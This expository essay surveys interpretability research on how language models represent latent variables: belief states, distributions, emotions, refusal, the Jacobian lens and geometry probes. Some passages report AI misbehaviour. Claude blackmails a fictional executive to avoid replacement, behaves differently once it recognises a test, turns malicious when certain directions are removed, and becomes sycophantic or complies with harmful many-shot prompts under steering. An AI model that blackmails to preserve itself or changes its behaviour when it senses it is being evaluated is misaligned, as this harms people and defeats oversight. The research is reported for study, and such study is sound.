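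Nothing about the normal distribution requires the curves to bend. To output one, a model has to give each number $n$ the logit

$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,n-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,n^2$$

plus a constant that softmax removes. Changing $\mu$ alters only the first coefficient, so a straight line in activation space could represent every mean, and a flat plane could represent every combination of mean and spread. Llama's layout is more complicated. When the researchers added the shift along one curve to the shift along the other, the result did not match the real activations for that combination of $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

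They also trained a linear classifier to tell nine values of the mean $\mu$ apart. It was right 87 per cent of the time in the first layer and 99 per cent in the last. The direction it learned for each value changed gradually with $\mu$, and they could estimate the direction for 350 from those for 300 and 400. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked less well on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction works for the whole range.

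#### After a sudden switch

To see how the activations move, Sarfati and colleagues drew 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched to a mean of 700. The mean of Llama's output soon settled near 700, but the standard deviation jumped at the switch and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. The activations left one region, passed through a region of high uncertainty and settled in another.

An ideal observer who assumed that all the numbers came from one normal distribution would adapt far more slowly than Llama. After 300 numbers from the new distribution, it would expect a mean of about 392 and a standard deviation of about 196. Llama's faster response can still be reasonable, because an observer who allowed for sudden changes would also discount the old numbers. When the input kept switching between two distributions, Llama adapted faster at later switches, which is early evidence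 that it also picks up the pattern of switching.

#### Straight and curved steering

The steering experiment aimed to shift the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. For linear steering, the researchers subtracted the average last-layer activation for a mean of 300 from the average for 700 and added half the difference to the starting activations. This moved the mean but made the output distribution much wider than intended. When they instead followed a spline through the average activations for intermediate means, the mean shifted and the output stayed close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100.

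They also steered with the classifier's directions. Steering in a straight line from the direction for a mean of 300 towards the one for 700 again distorted the output. Combining the directions for intermediate values preserved the standard deviation, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

An equal mixture of the distributions for 300 and 700 would have two separate peaks, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224, but averaging their logits would give exactly the intended distribution. Linear steering could therefore have worked if Llama's activations had been laid out in the simplest way. It fails because they are not. This makes the case more informative than the weekday task, where an average of two days has no obvious right answer.

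I would still call $\mu$ and $\sigma$ close to output variables here, because Sarfati and colleagues define the curves by the output distributions that the activations produce, and both numbers can be read off those distributions. A wide output is ambiguous, as a prediction of 0.5 is for the coins. It can reflect a belief that the numbers are widely spread, or a belief that they are tightly grouped around an unknown mean. The experiments don't distinguish between these beliefs, though the next number should change them differently.

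### Steering as a change of prior

The hidden cause can also be the speaker's character. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say things such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want". Before the question, the prompt contained up to 128 similar questions, answered as a psychopath, a narcissist or some other persona would. The researchers also steered the model by adding $m$ times a vector for the persona to its activations.

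In their account, each example is evidence that the persona is speaking, while steering changes the prior, that is, how probable the persona was before any evidence. Bayes' rule adds the two effects if one measures belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for the persona divided by the probability against it:

$$\log\text{-odds}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ is the starting value without examples or steering, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The exponent makes later examples count for less than earlier ones.

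With the invented values $a=1$, $b=-4$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the model answers as the persona would about 2 per cent of the time when there are no examples or steering. Sixty-four examples raise this to 50 per cent, as do sixteen examples combined with steering of strength 2. Near 50 per cent, a small change in the number of examples or the steering strength produces a large change in behaviour. This may explain why some models suddenly comply with prompts that contain many examples of harmful answers.

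The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama's behaviour across five personas. It also predicted how many examples the model needed to reach 50 per cent, with a correlation of 0.97.

These impressive figures are stronger evidence that the effects of examples and steering add together than that the model holds beliefs. Once $\alpha$ is fixed, the formula is an ordinary logistic regression with two inputs. It would fit any model in which examples and steering each add something to the logit of "yes" or "no", whether or not the model represents a probability distribution over speakers. The fit also breaks down when steering is very strong. Steering usually works in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues considered only whether the persona is present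 or absent, so they don't show how a belief over several possible speakers would be laid out.

### From letter strings to natural text

Pretrained language models can form beliefs about processes that were almost certainly not in their training data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models with strings generated by 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed. Each string used up to three different letters and was 20,000 tokens long, and the models' predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. Linear probes then recovered the beliefs with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. Where the beliefs contained more than the next-letter probabilities, the probes recovered more of the beliefs than those probabilities could explain.

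Ordinary text is harder because nobody knows the process that produced it. In principle, a hidden Markov model with enough states, possibly infinitely many, can describe any source of text. But infinitely many such models describe the same source equally well, so the text doesn't determine which hidden causes are the real ones. In 2024 Shai and colleagues pointed out that the full set of beliefs about natural language would need more dimensions than a language model has. The language model would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet predict how.

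Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known cause to otherwise normal text. While Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents, he steered it along one of eight unrelated sparse-autoencoder directions at a time. He arranged the directions in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours. Because he knew exactly how the steering altered each word's probability, he could compute the correct belief at every token about which direction was active. He then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the documents alone.

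| | $R^2$ of the belief probe | Active direction identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1 | 76.2% |
| Model trained on the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Model trained on random jumps | 0.41 | 52% |

Guessing would identify the right direction 12.5 per cent of the time. The model in the last row was trained on text in which the active direction could change to any of the other seven, so there was no ring to learn, yet the probe did almost as well on it. Most of the readout therefore comes from recognizing the current direction from the words. Information about which direction tends to follow which adds only about 0.08 to $R^2$. The two models were indistinguishable before a document's first change of direction, when that information is useless.

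The experiment also connects beliefs with the circles of weekdays and months. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each of the eight directions, using only the text before the first change so that the previous direction couldn't influence the result. A ring in the correct order explained 38 per cent of the variation between these averages, more than any of the 2,519 other possible orders. The ring didn't appear in the first two principal components. The eight directions were unrelated at the start, so their order can only have come from how they followed one another in the text.

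The evidence is thin for text without a planted cause. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents and found 13 candidates. Because several sparse-autoencoder features can span a triangle by accident, the paper tested whether a position inside the shape predicts more than any single feature does. Three candidates clearly passed near the corners and four in the interior. The paper calls this preliminary evidence, and even a clear pass would not show what the corners represent.

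### Whether the model uses the belief

In 2024 Shai and colleagues said they had not directly tested whether their transformers use the beliefs for Bayesian updating. Their regression, rather than the transformers, may have computed the beliefs from traces of recent tokens. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) compares trained transformers with an untrained one, because being able to read a belief does not show that training produced it.

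*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) returns to the original Mess3 network, where the correct output for any altered belief is known exactly. It concludes that unregularized probes, which are trained without a penalty for large weights, favour features that don't respond faithfully to interventions. One likely reason is that such a probe can rely on directions in which the activations hardly vary. These directions may help the probe read a belief even though the model makes little use of them.

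*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe recovered the correct belief from OLMo-2-1B with a high $R^2$, yet interventions failed even when they replaced the whole activation, so the probe's choice of directions can't have been the only problem. Balcells and colleagues found a milder mismatch. In most of their cases, a readout trained on intermediate activations predicted the next letter better than the model did, so the models seem to contain information that they don't fully use.

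Interventions worked in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), where transformers learned to predict the behaviour of interacting agents and kept a belief about each agent in a separate subspace. The researchers replaced one of these beliefs with the belief from another sequence and compared the new prediction with the one Bayes' rule gives for the altered combination of beliefs. They could change beliefs one agent at a time this way, and they also tested mixtures of the old and new beliefs. They conclude that the transformer had learned how predictions depend on beliefs and hadn't just memorized cases.

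Balcells and colleagues intervened on pretrained models in the subspace their probes had identified. Patching or steering within it left the predictions about as accurate as those of the unaltered model, whereas inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. This is good evidence that language models use information from that subspace, at least for long strings of letters.

The results on both sides are compatible because they concern different models, layers and probes. At least some models use a belief when they predict the next token. It is harder to show that they use the part of the belief that affects only later predictions. In the coin example, a researcher could change the belief from (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (0, 1, 0) and check that the predicted probability of heads stays at 0.5. If the model uses that part of the belief, the prediction should still be 0.5 after a head, instead of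 rising to 0.68.

A transformer could fail this test even if it tracks beliefs well. In the one-layer models that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, each position computes its belief from token embeddings, not from the beliefs at earlier positions, so changing the belief at one position can't affect the next. In a deeper model, the change can reach later positions only through the layers above it. A failed intervention may therefore mean that researchers changed the belief at too late a layer, after the information had already passed to later positions.

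## Emotion, refusal and other variables no single word expresses

Bigelow and colleagues asked yes-or-no persona questions, so a single token shows the model's belief about the speaker. In most conversations, a disposition shows only in the answer as a whole. An angry reply and a calm one may give the same facts, and a refusal can be worded in many ways.

### Scoring a whole answer

In the weekday task, Wurgaft and colleagues could group prompts by their correct answer and describe each output by the probability of each day. Refusal has no list of values and no answer token, so neither step is possible. The probability that a model refuses a request $x$ is

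$$P(\text{refusal}\mid x)=\sum_{y\in R}P(y\mid x)$$

where $R$ contains every possible answer that counts as a refusal. Nobody can list them all. Researchers instead let the model write a number of answers and have a judge label each one. The judge may be a person, a small classifier or another language model.

If the true rate is 22 per cent, the rate measured from 50 answers will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. The measured rate also depends on where the judge draws the boundary of $R$, and a judge that looks for one quality can overlook another. For example, a judge of tone will score a string of swear words as very negative whether or not it makes sense.

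Researchers also need a way to group activations that doesn't depend on the answer. They can use texts that people have labelled, have a model write texts to specification, or prompt the model for ratings.

### Four maps of emotion

Psychologists often describe an emotion with two numbers, valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (from calm to agitated). In an older theory, the emotions form a circle when plotted on these two axes. Many psychologists now prefer a V with neutral at its tip, because strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, tend to be more arousing than mild ones.

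Several teams have looked for this plane in language models. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) and *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) both used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled with any of 27 emotions or as neutral. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) used stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* used a model's own ratings of short stories.

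| Study | Models | Source of the emotion labels | How the team scored behaviour | Did it change activations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Weber | Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | people | three human raters | in one small test |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | people | automatic scores for tone and refusal | yes |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | the instruction for each story | choices between activities, graded transcripts | yes |
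| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B | the model | six ratings after each sentence | no |

Sofroniew and colleagues computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the activations over about 1,200 stories and subtracting the average over all emotions. The first principal component of these vectors accounts for 26 per cent of their variation and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. The second accounts for 15 per cent and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. The team finds this unsurprising and expects even a simple embedding model to give a similar layout. The way people use emotion words may be enough to produce this layout, as with the circle of months.

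Sun and colleagues asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, then looked for the combination of principal components that best matched the ratings. In Llama the correlation was 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but a combination of several components can fit 27 ratings partly by chance. In a harder test, on 44,728 English words that people had rated, the correlations were at most 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. The arousal axis therefore explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in human ratings of single words. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends more on context than valence does.

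They also describe the emotions as lying on a circle. They measure circularity by dividing the average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances, which gives 4.1 for Llama, 3.1 for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for Qwen3-14B. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8, so the evidence for a ring rather than a disc is weak in the two Qwen models.

Choi and Weber found a V shape instead. They trained a classifier for each pair of emotions and treated its accuracy as the distance between the two. They then placed the emotions on a plane, preserving these distances as closely as possible. The layout agreed with human ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. But a plane leaves out most of the structure. In Gemma the variation is spread over about 17 dimensions, out of a possible 19 for the 20 emotions analyzed. Almost every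 pair is easy to tell apart, so the emotions are nearly equally far from one another, and valence and arousal account for only slight differences in distance.

Emotion is also an output variable in this experiment, because the prompt asks the model to pick one emotion from a list. The models matched the human label only 14 to 21 per cent of the time, and the maps use only the comments they classified correctly. Activations for misclassified comments lay closer to the boundary between the right emotion and the wrong one. These activations might lie between the two emotions, or they might only contain little of either.

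### A story as a path

Researchers at Goodfire tracked how Llama 3.1 8B represents emotion over the course of short stories. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate the story so far for surprise, disgust, anger, happiness, sadness and fear, each from 0 to 10. In separate runs without the questions, they saved the activation at the last token of each sentence and fitted a surface to these activations. As a story turns from happy to sad, its activations trace a winding path over the surface.

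The six numerical ratings are a practical substitute for the missing answer token. Goodfire trusts them because probes can predict them from activations computed before anyone asked about emotions. This shows that the information can be decoded, but neither the probes nor the fitted surface shows that Llama uses it to predict what comes next. Goodfire suggests treating each point on the path as a belief about the emotional situation, but reports no test in which researchers moved a story to another point and checked how it continued.

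### Changing the emotion

Sun and colleagues changed the model's activations by adding vectors in twelve directions of the valence–arousal plane while it answered neutral prompts, then scored the answers with two automatic tools. On a scale from 1 to 5, pushing towards positive valence raised the valence of the text by 0.75, and pushing the other way lowered it by 0.73. Pushing arousal up raised arousal by 0.50, but pushing towards positive valence also raised it by 0.49. They attribute this to the known tendency of strongly pleasant or unpleasant wording to read as more agitated.

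Choi and Weber steered Llama-3-70B-Instruct towards joy or anger while it responded to the prompt "Write one sentence." Some steering vectors went directly from one emotion to the other. Others combined a shift to neutral with a shift from neutral to the target, which was meant to follow the bend of the V. Three people who didn't know the conditions rated 20 sentences of each kind from 1 to 10.

| Target and route | Valence | Coherence |
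|---|---|---|
| Joy, direct | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| Joy, through neutral | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Anger, direct | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Anger, through neutral | 1.1 | 2.4 |

Steering towards anger mostly produced garbled profanity, which scored perfectly on valence but poorly on coherence. Steering through neutral didn't help, but it may have been a poor test of the curve, because adding two shifts to the same activation is the same as adding one straight shift.

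Sofroniew and colleagues measured how emotion vectors affect Claude's choices as well as its tone. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and computed an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low. Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens that name an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, enough to win about 77 per cent of comparisons with an activity that was previously its equal. Adding "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with how strongly its activation had correlated with preference before steering. A general disturbance of the model would not explain this pattern.

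In their best-known test, Claude plays an assistant at a fictional company and learns from emails that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more frequent, and adding the "calm" vector made it rarer. The added vectors were at most a tenth as long as a typical activation, which makes it less likely that they simply broke the model.

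The results of the same test depend heavily on how responses are judged. When the researchers subtracted a large amount of "calm", the model often emailed the whole company about the affair. The blackmail rate doesn't count these emails as blackmail because they leave the executive nothing to bargain for. The team also had to use an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognizes the scenario as a test so readily that it doesn't blackmail anyone.

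#### A passing emotion or a lasting state

The emotion vectors in Claude mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person's anger usually lasts longer than a sentence. Their values at the colon just before Claude's reply correlate at 0.87 with the emotion of the reply, compared with 0.59 for their values at the end of the user's message. One set of directions represents the emotion of whoever is speaking, and another, nearly perpendicular set represents the emotion of the other party. Neither set is specific to Claude, since the same directions also represent the emotions of two invented characters.

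Sofroniew and colleagues then trained a probe to read a speaker's lasting emotion even where the text doesn't express it. Choosing among 15 emotions, the probe was right 39 to 83 per cent of the time on held-out dialogues, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, the passages with the strongest readings had little to do with emotion, so the researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data. If Claude does keep track of a lasting emotion, it may do so by looking back at earlier tokens when needed.

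The team calls its findings "functional emotions" and does not claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions whether these even function like human emotions. It argues that the pattern of brain activity behind each human emotion varies, and that emotions reorganize attention, decision speed and motivation, while Claude's vectors alter its output without a comparable reorganization. The objection is more to the word "emotion" than to the experiments, in which changing the "desperate" vector changed what the model did.

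### Refusal, sycophancy and persona

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal in language models. But Wollschläger and colleagues later found several directions that together form a cone, which is the set of all points reached by adding the directions in zero or positive amounts. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) found that different kinds of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, have separate representations. Chen and colleagues (2025) described persona vectors, which are directions for character traits.

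A single direction can control refusal even if a whole cone of directions does too. Suppose the model refuses when the activation extends far enough along some direction $w$. A push along any other direction has the same effect multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. At a cosine of 0.2, the push has to be five times as large to have the same effect. Random directions are nearly perpendicular to $w$, so in 4,096 dimensions a push along one typically has to be more than 60 times as large and will seem to do nothing. Finding one direction that controls refusal therefore doesn't show that it is the only one.

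The arousal axis of Sun and colleagues is consistent with this. They derived it from emotions, without any examples of refusals, yet steering along it changed how often the models refused. On one set of test questions, lowering arousal raised the refusal rate from 20 to 86 per cent, according to a classifier trained to detect refusals. Raising arousal reduced refusals and made the models more sycophantic, while steering along random directions had neither effect.

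One simple mechanism proposed for how steering affects refusal is lexical mediation. Refusals tend to contain words such as "sorry" and "can't", while compliant answers contain words such as "sure", and the two groups lie in different parts of the valence–arousal plane. Steering changes the probability of these words, and the rest of the answer follows from them. If so, the vector acts on a few words that commit the model to one kind of answer, rather than causing refusal by making the model calm. A variable that seemed to describe the whole answer would then work partly like an output variable.

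None of this establishes whether refusal, sycophancy or persona lies on a curve, or whether a direction is enough to describe it. A typical steering vector is a straight line between two average activations, so a study that uses such vectors can't detect a curve. Choi and Weber looked for curvature in emotions, using a classifier's accuracy to measure distance. For most pairs of emotions, the shortest route through neighbouring emotions was 1.0 to 1.8 times the straight-line distance in Gemma and 0.8 to 1.4 times in Mistral. No route can really be shorter than a straight line, so classifier accuracy must be a rough measure of distance. They conclude that the space is slightly curved and that straight lines approximate it well.

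Intermediate values would be a better test. If a curve runs from calm to rage through irritation, following it should produce irritated answers, while a straight path might produce something else. The smooth changes that Sun and colleagues report don't settle this, because they are averages over many answers, and an average can rise steadily even if every answer is either neutral or strongly emotional.

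### What a model could say but hasn't

Emotions and refusals leave traces in a model's answer, but other contents of its activations never reach the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, describes a method for finding the contents that the model could put into words. The title refers to a theory of consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people can describe and deliberately use only a small part of what their brains process, and the theory holds that this part sits in a shared workspace. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

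#### The Jacobian lens

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation in layer $\ell$ would change the final activations at the same position and all later ones. They average this effect over many positions and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at position $t$. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation along the "spider" direction makes the model, on average, more likely to output "spider" now or later. Averaging over many texts matters because in a single text the same change might affect the output for reasons specific to that text.

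The researchers read an activation by listing the tokens whose directions it matches best. They define the J-space as the set of points formed by adding a few token directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It consists of a great many cones, one for each choice of tokens. The part of an activation in the J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation.

#### Spiders, ants and Spanish

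Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens lists it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activation's positions along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer became "6". Similar swaps gave the predicted answer for 70 per cent of two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5. These swaps worked in earlier layers than swaps of the answer itself, so "spider" is a latent variable and not an early form of "8".

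To test whether the J-space is special, the team also derived representations of concepts by averaging activations instead of using the lens. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped the two parts separately.

| What the researchers swapped | The new item became one of the five likeliest reports | The answer to a two-step question changed as predicted |
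|---|---|---|
| Lens directions alone | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The rest | 5% | 28% |

The method itself partly produces the difference in the first column, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The second column is stronger evidence, since the model never outputs the intermediate concept. When the researchers swapped the rest but held the J-space fixed, the figure fell from 28 to 6 per cent, so most of that effect had also passed through the J-space.

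Other tasks don't depend on it. Given a passage in Spanish, Claude can name the language, name an author who wrote in it, and continue the text. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", Claude called the passage French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but still continued the passage in Spanish.

The count of characters in a line behaves the same way. When Claude continued wrapped text, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When Claude was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the lens, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model must have the count in both cases, since it breaks lines in about the right places. The lens shows the count only when the model has to report it or reason with it, so a variable missing from the lens may still be in use.

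The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a range of layers. The most extensive removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. It also made the model worse at writing sonnets and translating, but barely affected its ability to judge the sentiment of a text or find an answer in a passage.

Another language model judged whether Claude used the language of experience when describing its own experience. A milder version of the removal sharply lowered the score, while random changes of the same size had little effect. The same happened when Claude described what another person was going through. The J-space therefore seems to support this way of writing in general, so the result is poor evidence about whether Claude has experiences.

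Dispositions can also show up in the lens as words. In tests of misaligned behaviour, the lens showed "panic" and "leverage" where the text mentioned neither. It sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognized the test. Removing the directions for these words could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not.

#### Where the lens fails

The lens has a direction only for concepts that a single token names, although the researchers describe extensions to longer phrases. Swapping one small number for another often failed. The model may calculate with these numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't align with the lens's directions for number words. The lens's readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, which could mean either that those layers contain nothing for it to read or that it can't read what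 they contain.

Another experiment avoids that doubt because it doesn't need the lens. The researchers fed the model a mixture of the embeddings of two country names and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country as the proportions changed, then switched abruptly to the other. This resembles the plateaus around the weekdays and suggests that a model may settle on one value of a variable before reasoning with it.

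All of these results concern Anthropic's own models. The method is also less suited to a disposition such as growing impatience with a user, which may have no token of its own. The lens might miss it, or might spread it over "again", "still" and "sigh", in which case someone would have to recognize the pattern.

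## Testing for a variable one has already guessed

The Jacobian lens produces a list of words, and the researcher has to recognize a variable in it. In most studies, researchers instead name a variable first, collect prompts for which they know its value, and look for a pattern in the activations that varies with it. For places and dates, they first used this approach to find a direction and later to work out a shape.

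### A map of the world in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran Llama 2 models on names such as "Los Angeles" and "Cleopatra" and saved the activation at the last token of each name. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict the latitude and longitude of each place, or the year associated with each person, work or headline. The table shows the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters.

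| Names | $R^2$ | Proximity error | Proximity error, whole block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 (country) |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 (state) |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 (borough) |
| Historical figures, year of death | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 (century) |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 (decade) |
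| News headlines | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 (year) |

A name's proximity error is the share of all names whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. A non-linear probe did hardly any better than a linear one, with an $R^2$ of 0.93 for places in the world.

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that such a probe could mislead. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country, such as "in France" or "in Japan", but does not represent where the countries are. A probe could multiply each direction by the latitude of its country and add up the results. It would put every town at the centre of the right country, but the map would come entirely from the probe's training data.

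The researchers tested this by training the probe without any places in one country, then using it on that country (last column of the table). The error more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not at the right coordinates. The researchers call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, because the model might instead have features for membership in regions that cross national borders. For dates, holding out a whole century or decade made little difference.

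### What the names give away

A probe can estimate a place's location from its name without using a language model. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) replaced the language model's activations with word embeddings, and the best of three sets of embeddings gave a median error of about 2,900 kilometres for places and 150 years for historical figures. Within a single country, the predicted and true coordinates correlated at no more than 0.13, and within a single century the dates correlated at 0.07. Associations between words are enough to put a town in roughly the right part of the world, but they hardly help to place it within its country. So a probe that places towns correctly within a country is much better evidence about the language model than one that only gets the continent right.

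Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring every probe against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best $R^2$ one can reach from some simple part of the input, such as the spelling of a name. The ceiling is the best one can reach from the whole input. The share of the gap that the probe covers is

$$U=\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

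Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies and probed them for the total weight of the evidence. On familiar data the largest model's probe scored 0.64, with a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.82, so $U=0.63/0.81$, or 78 per cent. On a different kind of data the score fell to 0.40, but the floor was 0.09 and the ceiling only 0.47, so $U$ was 82 per cent. The second kind of data was less informative, and the probe recovered about the same share of the available information, so the lower score is not evidence of a worse representation.

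Garg also reexamined four well-known studies of language models, including the one on geography. Some of their claims hold when measured against a floor computed from the input text alone, but the text largely explains others. Without a floor, the 0.91 for places in the world is hard to interpret.

### A contest between shapes

A linear probe for the year can't distinguish a straight line from a strongly curved one, and a circular probe assumes a circle. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) compares several shapes on the same activations. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* and applied it to questions about time. A typical prompt gives three birthdays: Alice was born on 16 May, Bob on 10 March and Charles on 29 June. It ends with "The oldest is", and the correct answer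 is "Bob". Since the answer is a name, Bob's birthday is a latent variable at the last token if the model represents it there.

The method has five steps.

1. Label each prompt with the birthday of the correct person, on a scale from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December. Bob's birthday is about 0.19.
2. Propose a shape and compute how far apart each pair of labels would be on it.
3. Turn these distances into coordinates, much as one can reconstruct a map from a table of distances between towns. This is classical multi-dimensional scaling.
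4. Fit a linear projection $W$ from the activations to the coordinates.
5. Apply $W$ to held-out activations and compare the distances between the projected points with the proposed distances.

The choice of shape enters only in the second step. For two labels that differ by $\delta$, four of the seven shapes give these distances:

| Shape | Formula | 1 January and early July | 1 January and 31 December |
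|---|---|---|---|
| Line | $\delta$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Semicircle | $2\sin(\pi\delta/2)$ | 1.41 | 2 |
| Circle | $2\sin(\pi\min(\delta,1-\delta))$ | 2 | 0 |
| Clusters | 1 for any two different labels | 1 | 1 |

The projection in the fourth step is an ordinary linear probe with several outputs:

$$W=Y^{\top}X\,(X^{\top}X+\alpha I)^{-1}$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the activations, the rows of $Y$ are the coordinates from the third step, both centred on their averages, and $\alpha$ penalizes large weights. The comparison in the fifth step gives a number called the stress:

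$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert Wx_i-Wx_j\rVert-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the proposed distance between prompts $i$ and $j$. Tiblias and colleagues report $-\log S$, so a higher score means a better fit. The held-out prompts are essential. The team used at most 500 activations per task, each with thousands of numbers, so a projection could fit almost any shape to the prompts it was trained on.

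### Which shapes won

These scores are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The last column gives the score of the best shape after Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels to remove any real pattern.

| Variable | Best shape | Score | Runner-up | Score | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | circle | 2.27 | circle, measured in steps | 2.21 | 1.00 |
| Date of a historical event | semicircle | 1.99 | logarithmic semicircle | 1.92 | 0.72 |
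| Duration | logarithmic line | 2.94 | logarithmic semicircle | 2.35 | 0.51 |
| How often something happens | logarithmic line | 3.57 | logarithmic semicircle | 2.02 | 0.52 |
| Time of day | circle | 1.21 | circle, measured in steps | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| Season | clusters | 6.85 | semicircle | 6.55 | 1.00 |

Most of the best fits were the expected ones, and with few exceptions they were the same in small models from three companies and in Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. In a separate test on cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map, scoring 2.29 against 1.93 in the same Llama model.

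The best shape on the list can still fit poorly. For the time of day, the circle scores barely more than it does on shuffled labels, and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the difference is only 0.07. The team says it could not recover a well-organized shape at the last token for this task, although there was a clear circle at the token where the prompt states the time. Raw scores may also favour some shapes over others, because with shuffled labels a circle scores about 1.0 and a logarithmic line about 0.5.

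In an ordinary cross-validation, the winning shape was not significantly better than the next two or three on most tasks. Tiblias and colleagues then repeated the analysis on 500 random resamples of the prompts, which separated the winners from the rest. Resampling shows that the differences are stable for prompts of this kind, but they are still small. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model may use several shapes for one variable and that there may be no single right answer. The comparison is uninformative when a variable has only two values. For "warm month" and "cold month", six of the seven shapes got exactly the same score, and the circle failed only because its formula puts the labels 0 and 1 at the same point.

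The researchers say the logarithmic lines for duration and frequency could be an artifact of the durations they chose, which were themselves roughly logarithmically spaced. If the lines are not an artifact, a model places a day and a week about as far apart as a month and several months.

### When the question changes

When the prompt kept the same three dates but ended in "The only person born in spring is", the best shape at the last token changed from a circle to four clusters, one for each season. The same happened when the question was about warm and cold months, or about morning and evening. Tiblias and colleagues conclude that the model reshapes its representation of the dates to suit the task.

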